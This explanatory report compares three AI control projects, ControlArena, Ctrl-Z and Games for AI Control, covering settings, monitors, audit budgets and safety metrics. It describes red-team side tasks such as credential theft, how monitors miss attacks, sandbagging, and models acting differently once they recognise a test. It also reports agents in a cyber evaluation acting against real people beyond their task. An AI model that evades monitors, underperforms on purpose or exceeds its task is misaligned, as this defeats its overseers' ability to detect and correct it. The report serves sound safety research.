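# ControlArena, Ctrl-Z and Games for AI Control: what each measures and how they differ

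## What is a control evaluation, and what are these three projects?

A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around an AI model would prevent harm if the model were deliberately trying to cause it. Researchers give the model ordinary work in a simulated workplace, tell it to also pursue a harmful goal, and measure how often the safeguards stop the harm. They also measure how much of the ordinary work still succeeds, since safeguards could easily prevent harm by blocking everything, but that would make the model useless. These tests are the main tool of AI control, a field that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced with the paper *AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion* (2024).

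Alignment is the effort to build models that do not pursue harmful aims. People who work on AI control plan for the possibility that this effort has failed without anyone noticing. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* compares this to company security. A firm that takes security seriously assumes that some of its employees may be working for an adversary, because it cannot vet everyone perfectly. Similarly, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind treat the AI system as an untrusted insider in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. On this view, a scheming model can cause a catastrophe only if alignment and control both fail. Chally and Jenish (2026), in *Monitoring Untrusted Cyber-Offense Agents*, call the question behind the field "deliberately pessimistic": could people safely use a capable model that meant to do damage, by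 relying on weaker components that they trust?

### The parts of the test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, gives an example in *Introducing ControlArena*. An organisation wants to know whether it could safely let a powerful coding assistant write the files that configure its cloud servers. The *setting* is a simulated workplace with a codebase, tools and a way to score what happens. The *main task* is the legitimate work, which here is updating the configuration files. The *side task* is the harmful goal the model pursues during the test, which here is weakening the security of the same files. The side task is often a harmless stand-in for something worse. Chally and Jenish, for instance, had their model perform actions such as writing a marker file inside a container with no network connection, so that a successful attack damaged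 nothing.

A control evaluation usually involves two models. The *untrusted model* is the capable one, and researchers treat it as possibly hostile whether or not they have evidence that it is. The *trusted model* is usually weaker, and researchers assume it is not hostile, mostly because it is weak. A model is scheming if it hides its aims and works to defeat the safety measures around it. The only way Redwood Research knew to rule out scheming with confidence was to show that the model was incapable of it. Redwood gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that lacked this ability.

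That same weakness makes the trusted model a poor replacement for the untrusted one. A Redwood Research post, *Why it's hard to make settings for high-stakes control research*, therefore requires settings in which frontier models are reasonably good at the main tasks and weaker models are much worse. Otherwise the best approach would be to give all the work to the trusted model, and the test would reveal little about the harder case where the work requires an untrusted model.

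The *protocol* is the set of safeguards around the untrusted model, tested as a whole. The *trajectory* is the full record of a run, with every action and its result. Most protocols include a *monitor*, a model that reads all or part of the trajectory and rates how suspicious it looks with a *suspicion score*. In AISI's example, the organisation uses the trusted model's code in place of the untrusted model's whenever the score is too high. Other protocols send the most suspicious runs to human reviewers, who have time for only a few. The *audit budget* is the share of honest trajectories that the reviewers can check, which Chally and Jenish say is typically 1–5% of runs.

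Monitors are also used outside tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one frontier AI agent to watch another, reviewing its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. AISI's pre-release testing of models indicates that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, so developers have a practical reason to measure how well a monitor works before they depend on it.

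A control evaluation pits a *blue team*, which supplies the protocol, against a *red team*, which supplies the attacking model's behaviour. The red team can do this by prompting the untrusted model or, as Shah and colleagues note, by training it further. The teams are roles and need not be separate groups; at Redwood Research, the same project develops both the protocols and the attacks on them.

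Researchers test each protocol in two kinds of run. In *honest mode* the untrusted model receives only the main task, and in *attack mode* it also receives the side task. Attack-mode runs measure the protocol's *safety*, or how well it stops harm, and honest-mode runs measure its *usefulness*, or how much legitimate work it lets through. Researchers need both to judge a monitor, because one that flags every trajectory has a perfect *catch rate* (the share of attack trajectories it flags) but the worst possible *false-positive rate* (the share of honest trajectories it flags).

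Chally and Jenish, for example, ran 300 trajectories on 25 tasks, each of which required an agent to reproduce a known, patched software vulnerability. The untrusted model, which had 14 billion parameters, was also given a side task in 150 runs and did only honest work in 75. The trusted model, half the size, attempted the same honest work in the remaining 75 so that the researchers could compare how useful the two models were. These tasks make the monitor's job harder than in ordinary programming, because the legitimate work already looks like an intrusion.

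A protocol can also succeed when the model attacks. Redwood Research recommends counting it as a win for the blue team if the protocol catches the model in the act, because the developer then has clear evidence of serious misalignment and is far more likely to shut the system down until someone finds a credible solution.

### Capability and inclination

A control evaluation measures what a model could do against the safeguards. It doesn't measure what the model is inclined to do, so the red team tells the model to attack.

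According to Redwood Research's *AI Control* page, researchers can test for control by measuring a model's ability to subvert the safeguards instead of its propensity to do so. Propensity is very hard to measure in a model that may be scheming. If a developer watches a model for months and sees only good behaviour, the model could be aligned, or it could be scheming and trying to look aligned. Redwood Research holds that known techniques are not enough to tell the two apart. Ability is easier to measure. If a competent red team works hard to get the model past the protocol and fails, the model's intentions matter much less, because acting on bad ones would probably not succeed.

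A control evaluation is related to the older dangerous-capability evaluation, in which researchers test whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing, such as replicate itself and operate on its own. Redwood Research treats the older test as a special case of a control evaluation in which the developer has no safeguards. When there are safeguards, researchers test whether the model can cause harm in spite of them. They estimate how likely harm is if the model attacks, without estimating the probability of an attack.

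It therefore matters less if the model knows it is being tested. In the discussion under *Why it's hard to make settings for high-stakes control research*, one participant reported that frontier models recognised alignment tests despite the participant's efforts to make them realistic, and expected the same problem in control experiments. Another participant disagreed, because researchers running a control evaluation instruct the model to attempt the side task, which makes it obvious that this is some kind of test, and they want to learn whether the attempt works.

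Tests of inclination are much more exposed to the problem of models recognising a test. The researcher sets up a temptation and watches whether the model gives in, so a model that recognises the set-up may behave well for that reason alone. It may also behave badly because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has consequences. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use when asked directly. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1.0 is perfect separation, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. The benchmark does not measure how often models consider unprompted whether they are being tested.

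There is some evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In November 2026, peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* reported an experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The model took an illegitimate shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the preceding version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% against 53%). The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative, but a fall that large would invalidate an inclination test, because a researcher who saw only the 7% would badly misjudge the model. The rate in real use may not be 34% either.

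Anthropic's own testing raises a similar problem. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company examined the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated behavioural audits, and found that in 43% of transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how far the behaviour moved or in which direction, so readers cannot correct for it.

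Control evaluations can still be affected by sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Li and colleagues list sandbagging among the ways in which awareness can spoil a test of capability. A scheming model that follows the instruction to attack, but attacks badly on purpose, would make the protocol look stronger than it is. The red team therefore has to be at least as good at finding attacks as the model would be, and has to elicit the model's full ability. Redwood Research, which proposed the method, thinks this is feasible for the first generation of very useful AI systems, because the red team has more time to think, knows more about the safeguards and can learn from failed attempts. It does not think this is feasible for arbitrarily powerful systems. Even for a evaluation that put the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model below 1%, Redwood Research would guess that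 the real figure was more like 5% to 20%, given all the ways in which the evaluation itself might fail.

### The three projects

ControlArena is a software library that AISI built so that researchers would not have to write a new simulated workplace for every experiment. It provides ready-made settings, common protocols and the code to run them. It produces findings about a model only after someone chooses the model, a protocol and a setting and runs the test.

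Ctrl-Z is an experimental study from Redwood Research of agents, models that act in many steps by issuing commands and reading the results. The researchers built a setting for such agents and used it to develop protocols and attacks in response to each other. Ctrl-Z reports measurements on particular models and tasks.

Games for AI Control models a control evaluation mathematically, as a game in which the blue team chooses a protocol and the red team chooses an attack.

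This report relies on other works to describe Ctrl-Z and Games for AI Control, so it covers them in less detail than ControlArena.

Games for AI Control came first, in 2024. Ctrl-Z followed in April 2025, and AISI launched ControlArena publicly on 22 October 2025. An early version of ControlArena drew on Ctrl-Z. Its page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists a setting in which the model works through a command line, with tasks "derived from CTRL-Z paper" and based on questions from the programming site Stack Overflow.

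The library is older than its launch date suggests. The release log in piwheels' *control-arena* begins with a pre-release on 25 March 2025 and reaches version 8.2.0 by 16 October, six days before the launch. The PyPI description of the 26 March pre-release already includes the command-line setting, so work on the library and on Ctrl-Z must have overlapped. The library had reached version 11.4.0 by 1 December 2025. Comparing two ControlArena results therefore requires knowing which versions produced them.

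## What does ControlArena provide, and how does a run proceed?

Before ControlArena, control experiments were slow and resource-intensive, according to AISI, because each study needed its own infrastructure from scratch.

Results are also hard to compare when each group builds its own environment. If two groups report different catch rates, a reader cannot easily tell whether one had the better monitor or the easier environment. AISI, which developed the library with Redwood Research and other organisations, hoped that a shared platform would cut development time and make results easier to share and reproduce, but it did not estimate how much time would be saved. Researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research had already used the library by the time it launched. A year later, *Control OSWorld* (Sanchez del Rio and Terekhov, 2026) used it to build a setting in which the model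 operates a computer by mouse and keyboard.

The settings range from simple programming problems to large infrastructure codebases. They share an interface, so researchers can try an idea in a setting where runs are quick and then move it to a more realistic one with few code changes.

### The parts of the library

ControlArena splits an experiment into parts that researchers can change separately, so a change in the result has fewer possible causes.

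The setting contains the codebase, tools, tasks and scoring methods, so it determines what "harm" and "useful work" mean in the result. If the side task is to move credentials to the wrong place, a low rate of successful attacks is evidence about that kind of harm, and the same protocol might do worse against another kind.

A *policy* defines how a model behaves during the test. The red team works on the untrusted policy, which wraps the capable model, and can explicitly instruct that model to attempt sabotage. The trusted policy wraps a weaker model, which AISI describes as safe but likely to produce lower-quality code. Researchers can switch the untrusted policy from honest mode to attack mode, or substitute a stronger attacker, without changing anything else.

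An early release of the library also had a fixed policy, which replayed a saved sequence of actions in place of a live model. According to the release's PyPI description, the sequence could come from the log of an earlier run or from a solution that a person wrote. Replays are useful for comparing monitors because a live model may act differently in each run. When two monitors are given the same actions, any difference in their suspicion scores comes from the monitors. Users who wanted only those scores could skip scoring the tasks.

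The monitor produces the suspicion score. Researchers can set the threshold afterwards to match the audit budget, which they couldn't do with a plain verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". In more complex settings, the monitor may also edit the suspicious code, which AISI calls trusted editing.

A *micro-protocol* is the rule for what happens within a single task when something looks risky. AISI's example uses a rule it calls "defer to trusted", which replaces suspicious code with the trusted model's code. Other rules might require a person to approve the action. The choice of rule affects usefulness as well as safety. After a false alarm, deferral gives the user somewhat worse code, while a rule that halted the work would give them nothing.

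A *macro-protocol* combines the rules for single tasks with rules that apply across many of them. AISI's example is a rule that shuts the model down after repeated suspicious attempts. Such a rule can make a mediocre monitor much more valuable. Suppose a monitor flags 30% of attacks, each independently. A model that attacks once has a 70% chance of going unnoticed, but one that attacks in ten tasks has only about a 3% chance of never being flagged. A shutdown rule would therefore stop most persistent attackers. It would help much less if a single successful attack could cause a catastrophe. The independence assumption is also optimistic, since a monitor that misses one attack will probably miss similar ones.

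### From task to score

To run AISI's example of the coding assistant and the cloud configuration files, researchers first choose the setting, the protocol, the mode and the two models. In the early release, they could do this with a single command. That release's sample configuration used GPT-4o as the trusted model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the untrusted one. Both models are now far behind the frontier.

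ControlArena then hands the run to Inspect, AISI's general software for evaluating language models. AISI made Inspect open source in May 2024 and uses it for many of its own frontier evaluations, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. An ordinary Inspect evaluation has three main components, which UK AISI's *Inspect* sets out:

- a dataset, which contains the samples, each with a prompt and either the right answer or guidance for grading;
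- one or more solvers, which take the prompt and produce a result, either by calling the model once or by letting it work as an agent with tools;
- a scorer, which evaluates the result by comparing text, by asking another model to grade it, or by some custom method.

ControlArena adds to these components the assumption that the model is hostile. Its settings supply the tasks and scorers, and its protocols replace the solver, so the untrusted model always works with safeguards around it.

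Inspect can run the model's actions in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits access to outside systems and data. UK AISI considers this necessary for agents because they can run arbitrary code. The need is especially clear in a control evaluation, where the red team has told the model to do harm.

A sandbox protects only against the connections it closes. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, which went beyond their assigned task. The agents had internet access because the evaluators wanted them to have the tools a real attacker would have. The evaluation tested cyber capability, not control, but the incident qualifies AISI's assurance, in ControlArena's launch announcement, that Inspect's sandboxes allow people to run evaluations securely. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment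 for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute responded by pausing its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightening its controls on internet access, monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reconsidering how it designed them. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its evaluation activity.

Once the sandbox is ready, the untrusted model starts on the configuration files. In attack mode it also tries to weaken their security, for instance by making the access rules too permissive. The monitor reads what the model has produced and gives it a suspicion score, and the micro-protocol compares that score with the threshold. Four results are possible:

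| Mode | Score | Whose code the organisation gets | What it means for the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Low | The untrusted model's | The work keeps its full quality |
| Honest | High | The trusted model's | A false alarm, which may lower usefulness |
| Attack | Low | The untrusted model's, with any vulnerability still in it | A safety failure, if the attack worked |
| Attack | High | The trusted model's | The protocol has removed the attack, and the update may still succeed |

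The setting's scorers then check whether the update works and whether the vulnerability is present. Researchers need both results and the suspicion score, because an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the protocol. If the untrusted model accidentally leaves the files secure, researchers should not credit the monitor for the lack of harm.

According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect writes a log for every evaluation by default. The log contains the input, output and score of each sample, any errors, and the number of tokens (the units in which models read and write text) that the models used. It also records whether the run finished, which AISI tells users to check before they analyse anything. If an error interrupts a run, researchers can resume it and keep the samples already completed.

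Researchers can then turn the logs into tables. UK AISI's *Log Dataframes* lists functions that produce one row per evaluation, per sample, per message or per event. For a control evaluation, the table with one row per sample is probably the most useful, because each row is one attempt at a task and researchers can sort the rows by mode, score and outcome. ControlArena's own analysis tools use the same logs to estimate how a macro-protocol, such as a shutdown rule, would have performed, so researchers don't need a new set of runs.

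This shortcut doesn't work for every question. If the protocol only flags trajectories for later review, the monitor doesn't affect what the untrusted model does, so researchers can test any threshold on existing logs. Under deferral, the threshold determines which model's code goes into the files. If a researcher lowers the threshold afterwards, the log may not contain trusted-model code for the cases that now exceed it. Those cases need a new run to show whether the update would still have worked.

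Researchers can also correct a sample's score in the logs, for example if the scorer had a bug. Inspect then recalculates the overall results and keeps the original score, along with who changed it and why. Later readers can see which scores someone changed by hand, which is valuable because a few misjudged attacks can noticeably shift a safety figure.

Other problems show up only in the transcripts. UK AISI's *Analysis* lists a scanning tool that searches them for misconfigured environments, refusals and signs that the model knew it was being tested. Refusals are a particular problem in attack mode because a model that declines the side task causes no harm, so a researcher who counted that run as a success for the protocol would overstate the protocol's safety. Inspect displays a count of refusals during a run, and users can choose to treat each one as a failed sample.

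### The settings in the early release

The PyPI description is for version 1.0.0, which AISI released between March and October 2025 and called a "very early research preview". Many versions have followed, so the list below describes the library's initial contents rather than its current ones.

Version 1.0.0 had three settings:

- *Infra*, the main focus, in which the model maintains systems that run on Kubernetes, a program that manages applications across a group of machines called a cluster;
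- *Bash*, the command-line setting with tasks from the Ctrl-Z study;
- *Apps*, in which the model solves programming problems from APPS, a public dataset, and the researchers check its solutions for backdoors, meaning hidden flaws that an attacker could use later.

APPS was already familiar in the field because Redwood Research had used it for its first control paper. For the more ambitious infrastructure setting, AISI wanted tasks that took more than 50 steps and environments that closely matched the internal codebases of AI companies, where an unsafe action by an agent could plausibly lead to people losing control of a model.

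It had four main tasks:

- *AddUnitTests*: write tests for the code that trains a model, including the parts that load data and move files to and from cloud storage;
- *AimSetup*: install a server that keeps track of experiments, and connect the training code to it;
- *HelmChartRefactor*: tidy up the templates that tell Kubernetes how to deploy an application;
- *PrometheusSetup*: install a monitoring system that collects performance data from the applications in the cluster.

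There were two side tasks. In *K8sNetworkVulnerability*, the model tries to reach resources in parts of the cluster that should be closed to it. In *SecretExfiltrationAwsCredentials*, it tries to move a cloud account's credentials elsewhere in the cluster.

Either side task could accompany any main task, which gave eight pairs. For each main task, researchers could run the model once in honest mode and once with each side task, then compare the three runs. Testing every pair helps them work out why a monitor missed an attack. A monitor that misses credential theft alongside every main task is probably bad at recognising that theft, but if it misses the theft only while the model is installing the monitoring system, the legitimate work may be making the theft harder to notice.

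Eight pairs are still a small sample of what an agent could do, and they contain only two kinds of harm. AISI was aiming for thousands of combinations across about ten environments. It planned to concentrate on three categories of side task: stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), stealing secrets such as passwords, and setting up copies of a model that run without oversight. Only one of the two side tasks in version 1.0.0, stealing credentials, clearly belongs to one of these categories.

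The release also included tools for writing solutions by hand and running the scorers on them. At that point the tools worked only in the infrastructure setting. Researchers can use them to check a scorer before using it to judge a model. If a person has completed both the main task and the side task but the scorer marks either one as failed, the scorer is wrong.

By the public launch in October 2025, AISI was describing an "infrastructure-as-code" setting built around cloud configuration files. The list for version 1.0.0 has no setting with that name, and none of its four main tasks matches the task in AISI's example.

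### What makes a setting good

A shared library saves researchers from rebuilding a setting, but a flaw in one setting can affect every study that uses it. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* therefore gives conditions that a new setting should meet, each of which guards against a different misleading result. It credits these conditions to a 2025 essay by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research.

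**Researchers can reliably check whether the model completed the main task and whether it caused the harm.** In a large experiment, these checks must be automatic. The definition of harm has to be especially firm, because the red team will look for the easiest way to satisfy it. Shlegeris gives the example of a side task that says only "inserts a security vulnerability". An attacking model does best by inserting the most trivial flaw that could count, since that looks the least suspicious. The monitor would then miss many attacks, and the result would suggest that it overlooks serious sabotage, when the flaws it missed hardly mattered. If the definition is too narrow, the scorer might not recognise real damage, and the protocol would look safer than it is. According to Shlegeris, both Redwood's first control paper and Ctrl-Z avoided the problem of trivial flaws by defining success at the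 side task objectively.

The check on the main task matters most for protocols that change the work. If a protocol rewrites suspicious code, its designers will adjust it until the usefulness score looks good. A weak test may pass code that the rewriting has broken, so the protocol would appear not to reduce usefulness. This risk is smaller when a monitor only flags trajectories for later review, because changing the monitor cannot affect how many main tasks succeed. Having another model do the check does not easily solve the problem. Shlegeris found that models often struggle to judge whether difficult work is correct, particularly when a model is also revising its own work to satisfy its own test.

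**Strong models do the main task much better than weak ones.** Without this gap, a protocol can discard the untrusted model's work and lose little. Suppose the untrusted model completes 80% of the main tasks and the trusted model completes 78%. A protocol that always uses the trusted model would stop every attack and keep 97.5% of the useful work, so a reader might conclude that safety requires almost no loss of useful work. If the trusted model completed only 30%, the same protocol would keep just 37.5%.

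Shlegeris advises against artificially creating a capability gap by choosing a very weak trusted model, because such models have trouble following basic instructions, and some promising protocols depend on the trusted model doing so. The untrusted model also has to be reasonably good at the main tasks. If it completed only one in twenty, every protocol would seem to reduce performance very little, because there would be few completed tasks to lose.

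This condition can stop holding over time, because tasks that separated strong models from weak ones in early 2025 may be easy for both now. Anyone who reuses an old setting with new models should therefore first run the trusted model alone on the main tasks, as Chally and Jenish did in their study of cyber agents.

**The side task should need no access that the main task does not.** Ctrl-Z broke this rule. Its side task involved contacting the internet, but few of its main tasks needed the internet, and those that did needed only a limited range of sites. If 2% of honest runs and every attack in such a setting used the network, a monitor that flagged all network use would catch every attack with a false-positive rate of 2%, which is within a typical audit budget. The monitor would seem able to recognise malicious behaviour, although it only detected network use. It would be useless in a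 workplace where honest agents used the internet all day. Shlegeris thinks that Ctrl-Z's figures would probably have changed substantially if its protocols had required the model to announce when a command needed the network.

The early infrastructure setting may have had a milder form of this problem. Both of its side tasks take place inside the cluster where the model already works, which is an improvement on a side task that needs the internet. Researchers can run either side task with any main task, but some pairings are more natural than others. A model installing a monitoring system has a natural reason to deal with the connections between applications, but a model writing unit tests has much less reason to, so a monitor might catch it simply because it touched the network rules. Researchers who used this setting would do well to report the catch rate for each main task separately.

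**Both teams can know what the possible side tasks are.** Some settings give every main task its own side task. Shlegeris describes one, SHADE-Arena, where an agent settling the debts from a group holiday also has to embezzle money. The attacking model learns its side task at the start of each run, but the protocol's designers are not supposed to know it. He considers this unrealistic because, although a hostile model might well notice opportunities its overseers had missed, nobody would give it a specific plan for each piece of work.

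The arrangement also makes progress hard to interpret. Each time the blue team tests its protocol, sees which attacks got through and improves the protocol, it learns a little more about the secret side tasks. If the catch rate rises, the protocol may have become better in general, or the blue team may have gradually adapted it to harms the team was not meant to know about. A short, fixed list of side tasks that both teams can read removes this ambiguity, and the two side tasks in the early infrastructure setting could serve as that list.

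If the setting tells every copy of the untrusted model its harmful goal, researchers also cannot fairly test protocols that divide the work into small pieces so that no single copy knows enough to plan an attack. Shlegeris would prefer the model to devise its own attacks. That comes closer to measuring what the model can do, and it makes the protocol less likely to work only against the attacks that researchers suggested.

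A setting can meet all of these conditions and still provide only indirect evidence about real deployment (Olmo, Zhang and Tracy, *Simulated Control Evaluations*, 2026). UK AISI sees particular promise in building settings from actual use. In its proposal, people would work with an AI code editor, and researchers would sometimes replace the assistant with a version that tries to sabotage the work when it thinks it can succeed.

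### Why settings are hard to build

Shlegeris wrote his essay to explain why Redwood put so much effort into settings. In his experience, a substantial fraction of the difficulty of control research lies in building settings where testing protocols against attacks gives meaningful results, though outsiders might expect the testing itself to be the hard part. Redwood Research's *An overview of areas of control work* likewise begins its list of promising work with developing and using settings.

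The conditions are hard to meet partly because they conflict. The main tasks must be too hard for weak models, but researchers find it increasingly difficult to make datasets that frontier models have not already mastered. They cannot easily have a model do this either, since a setting complicated enough to challenge the best models tends to be too complicated for those models to build. Harder tasks are also often harder to score. Models have become much better at building software since Shlegeris was writing in 2025, which should make them more useful for building settings, but also means that new settings have to be harder.

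Researchers also care about the kind of work a setting represents. Shlegeris is mainly worried about models that do AI research inside AI companies and misuse their access to computing power and unreleased models, so he wants tasks that resemble that work. This rules out many existing datasets. He did not think ordinary deployments could provide suitable tasks either, because agents at the time had little autonomy and little access to anything dangerous.

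For Redwood's first control paper, APPS offered a large supply of programming problems, and researchers could precisely define the harm, a backdoor in a short program. This partly hid the difficulty of finding settings, and Shlegeris did not realise then how much harder it would be for the projects that followed. He thinks he made a serious mistake by not putting more emphasis on the setting at the start of Ctrl-Z.

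## How are safety and usefulness calculated?

Researchers mostly agree on how to calculate usefulness, but they calculate safety in several ways. The same runs can score 60% safe under one formula and 90% under another.

### How honest runs set the threshold

Researchers set the threshold for the suspicion score according to the audit budget, not at a round number such as 50 out of 100, because monitors use the scale differently. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) adopt this approach from AI control. They fix the budget for false alarms and look for the monitor that detects the most harm within it. Their benchmark covers outsiders who misuse an agent, not agents that are themselves hostile.

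Suppose researchers have 200 honest trajectories and an audit budget of 5%. They sort the trajectories by suspicion score and set the threshold so that the monitor flags the top ten. If the tenth-highest score is 42 and the eleventh is 38, a threshold of 42 works (tied scores can make it impossible to hit the budget exactly). They then apply the same threshold to the attack trajectories. The false-positive rate is 10/200, or 5%, and the catch rate is the share of attack trajectories that score 42 or more. The researchers choose the threshold without using the attack trajectories, much as an organisation deploying the model would, since it would have plenty of ordinary work to calibrate on but probably no known attacks.

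A monitor's scores on honest work therefore matter as much as its scores on attacks. Sanchez del Rio and Terekhov had two monitors score the same GPT-5.2 trajectories, and both gave completed attacks an average of about 67 out of 100. Claude Haiku 4.5 also scored some honest runs between 60 and 70, so it needed a threshold of 69 to keep the false-positive rate at 5%. GPT-5.0-mini scored honest work lower, so a threshold of 26 achieved the same rate. At these thresholds, Haiku caught 25% of the completed attacks and GPT-5.0-mini caught 83%.

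A change in the average attack score may also have little effect on the catch rate. When the same researchers improved the attack prompt for another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average score of its completed attacks fell from 68.4 to 63.5. But nearly all the attacks still scored above 15, the threshold at a 5% budget, so the catch rate fell only from 98.5% to 96.7%, a drop that could be due to chance.

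A catch rate means little without its audit budget. GPT-5.0-mini caught 83% of attacks at a 5% budget, 78% at 3% and 58% at 1%. Catch rates also need a baseline, and Chally and Jenish use random auditing, in which reviewers ignore the monitors' scores and read a random share of the runs. Random auditing catches about 5% of attacks at a 5% budget, so a monitor that does no better contributes nothing.

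### What happens when attacks are rare

The false-positive rate is a share of honest runs and the catch rate is a share of attack runs, so neither depends on how common attacks are. This helps because attacks are common in a control evaluation but should be rare in deployment. Pramod and colleagues avoid the F1 score, a popular measure of classifiers, because it changes with the proportion of harmful trajectories, which a benchmark's designers choose.

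Even when the catch rate stays the same, reviewers read more honest runs for each attack they find if attacks are rarer. For example, suppose a monitor catches 60% of attacks at a 5% budget. If 20 runs in every 1,000 are attacks, it flags 12 of them along with 49 honest runs, so about one flag in five is real. If only one run in 1,000 is an attack, reviewers read about 83 honest runs for each attack they find.

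*Precision* is the share of flagged runs that are attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports precision for detectors of agents that an outsider has taken over. One detector, with its threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, had a precision of 7.6% when 2% of runs were attacks, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. Those figures imply a false-positive rate of roughly 20%, far above the limits that control researchers usually assume. When one run in 1,000 was an attack, the estimated precision was 0.4%.

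### What AUROC leaves out

The same detector had an AUROC of 0.879, which sounds respectable. AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots a monitor's catch rate against its false-positive rate at every possible threshold. It is also the probability that a randomly chosen attack run gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest run, with ties counting as half. Researchers can calculate it without choosing a budget, so it is a useful summary of how well a monitor ranks runs.

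AUROC gives equal weight to every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, but 95% of that range is irrelevant to an organisation with a 5% budget. The two monitors that read GPT-5.2's trajectories had similar AUROCs (0.94 for GPT-5.0-mini and 0.92 for Haiku), but at a 5% budget one caught more than three times as many attacks as the other.

A monitor with a higher AUROC can have a lower catch rate. In an exploratory experiment, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) optimised a monitor for performance at low false-positive rates instead of across the whole curve. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its catch rate at a 10% budget rose from 78% to 81%. A version of the same change aimed at a 5% budget cut the catch rate from 72% to 57%, so this is not a reliable way to improve monitors.

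One remedy is a partial AUROC, which covers only low false-positive rates. Sanchez del Rio and Terekhov calculate it up to a false-positive rate of 3%, where GPT-5.0-mini scores 0.82 and Haiku 0.66. These scores reflect the practical difference between the models much better, but the catch rate at a stated budget is easier to interpret.

### Four numbers from the same 100 runs

The catch rate still leaves open which attack runs to count, and whether it matters that some of them failed. Suppose researchers run 100 attacks against a protocol in which a monitor reads each finished trajectory, with the threshold already set on honest runs. The results are:

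| | Monitor flags the run | Monitor misses the run |
|---|---|---|
| Model completes the side task | 30 | 10 |
| Model fails at the side task | 30 | 30 |

Researchers could reasonably report any of four numbers as the protocol's safety. The table below also gives each number for random audits at a 5% budget. On average, these audits would catch two of the 40 completed attacks and three of the 60 failures.

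| Measure | Calculation | Result | With random audits | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 60/100 | 60% | 5% | How often does the monitor flag a run in which the model was told to attack? |
| Catch rate among completed attacks | 30/40 | 75% | 5% | When an attack works, how often does the monitor flag it? |
| Safety ratio | 60/(60 + 10) | 86% | 12% | If the model keeps attacking, how likely is the protocol to catch it before an attack succeeds unnoticed? |
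| Runs without an undetected success | 90/100 | 90% | 62% | How often does a single attack attempt fail or get caught? |

Chally and Jenish measure safety by the plain catch rate, which depends on the attacker's performance as well as the monitor's. In their study, the untrusted model completed one side task in all 75 attempts but the other in only 37 of 75. If the model never really tried in some of the remaining runs, the monitor had little or nothing to find, so giving those runs a low score was not a mistake. They recommend that researchers always report how often the model completed the side task, because otherwise readers can't tell whether a low catch rate is due to the red team failing to attack or the monitor missing attacks.

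Sanchez del Rio and Terekhov avoid this by counting only completed attacks. GPT-5.2 completed the side task in only 69 of 318 attack runs, so the other 249 would have dominated an overall catch rate. But this method leaves a smaller sample, and with 69 attacks, the 95% confidence interval around GPT-5.0-mini's 83% runs from 71% to 90%. It also loses some information, because flagging a failed attack doesn't raise a monitor's score, although a real developer would learn just as much from that attack about the model's intentions.

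The 90% figure is the easiest to misread. It would be 60% with no monitor, because 60 of the 100 attacks failed by themselves. Attacks also fail by themselves in real experiments. When Olmo and colleagues ran attacks in LinuxArena, a setting for software agents, about a quarter succeeded, so roughly three quarters of the runs would have counted as safe without any safeguards. A figure like this is informative only when compared with the figure for an unprotected model.

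In all four numbers, a flag counts as a detection, on the assumption that the reviewer will recognise the attack in the flagged trajectory. This includes the 30 completed attacks that the monitor flagged, even though a monitor that reads finished trajectories flags them only after the side task is done. Such late detection may be acceptable if the harm is a backdoor that engineers can remove before anyone uses it. It is less acceptable if the model has already sent a password to an outsider, so some studies have the monitor score each step before it is executed.

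### The safety ratio as a race

Olmo and colleagues define safety as the probability of detecting an attack before an undetected success, and estimate it as:

P(detected) / (P(detected) + P(undetected and successful))

Both probabilities are shares of all attack runs, and "detected" includes attacks that fail.

The formula describes a model that attacks repeatedly until one side wins. In the 100-run example, each attempt has three possible outcomes. The monitor flags the attempt with probability 0.6, and the developer shuts the model down. The attempt succeeds unnoticed with probability 0.1, and the attacker wins. It fails unnoticed with probability 0.3, so nothing has changed and the model can try again.

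The chance that the monitor catches the model on the first attempt is 0.6. A catch on the second attempt requires the first to have failed unnoticed, so its chance is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. For the third it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.054, and so on. The total chance of a catch is 0.6/(1 − 0.3) = 0.6/0.7, or about 86%. Dividing by 0.7 leaves out unnoticed failures, which only postpone the result.

A shutdown rule again greatly reduces the risk from a persistent attacker. The model has a 14% chance of ever succeeding undetected with the rule, compared with about 65% over ten attempts without it.

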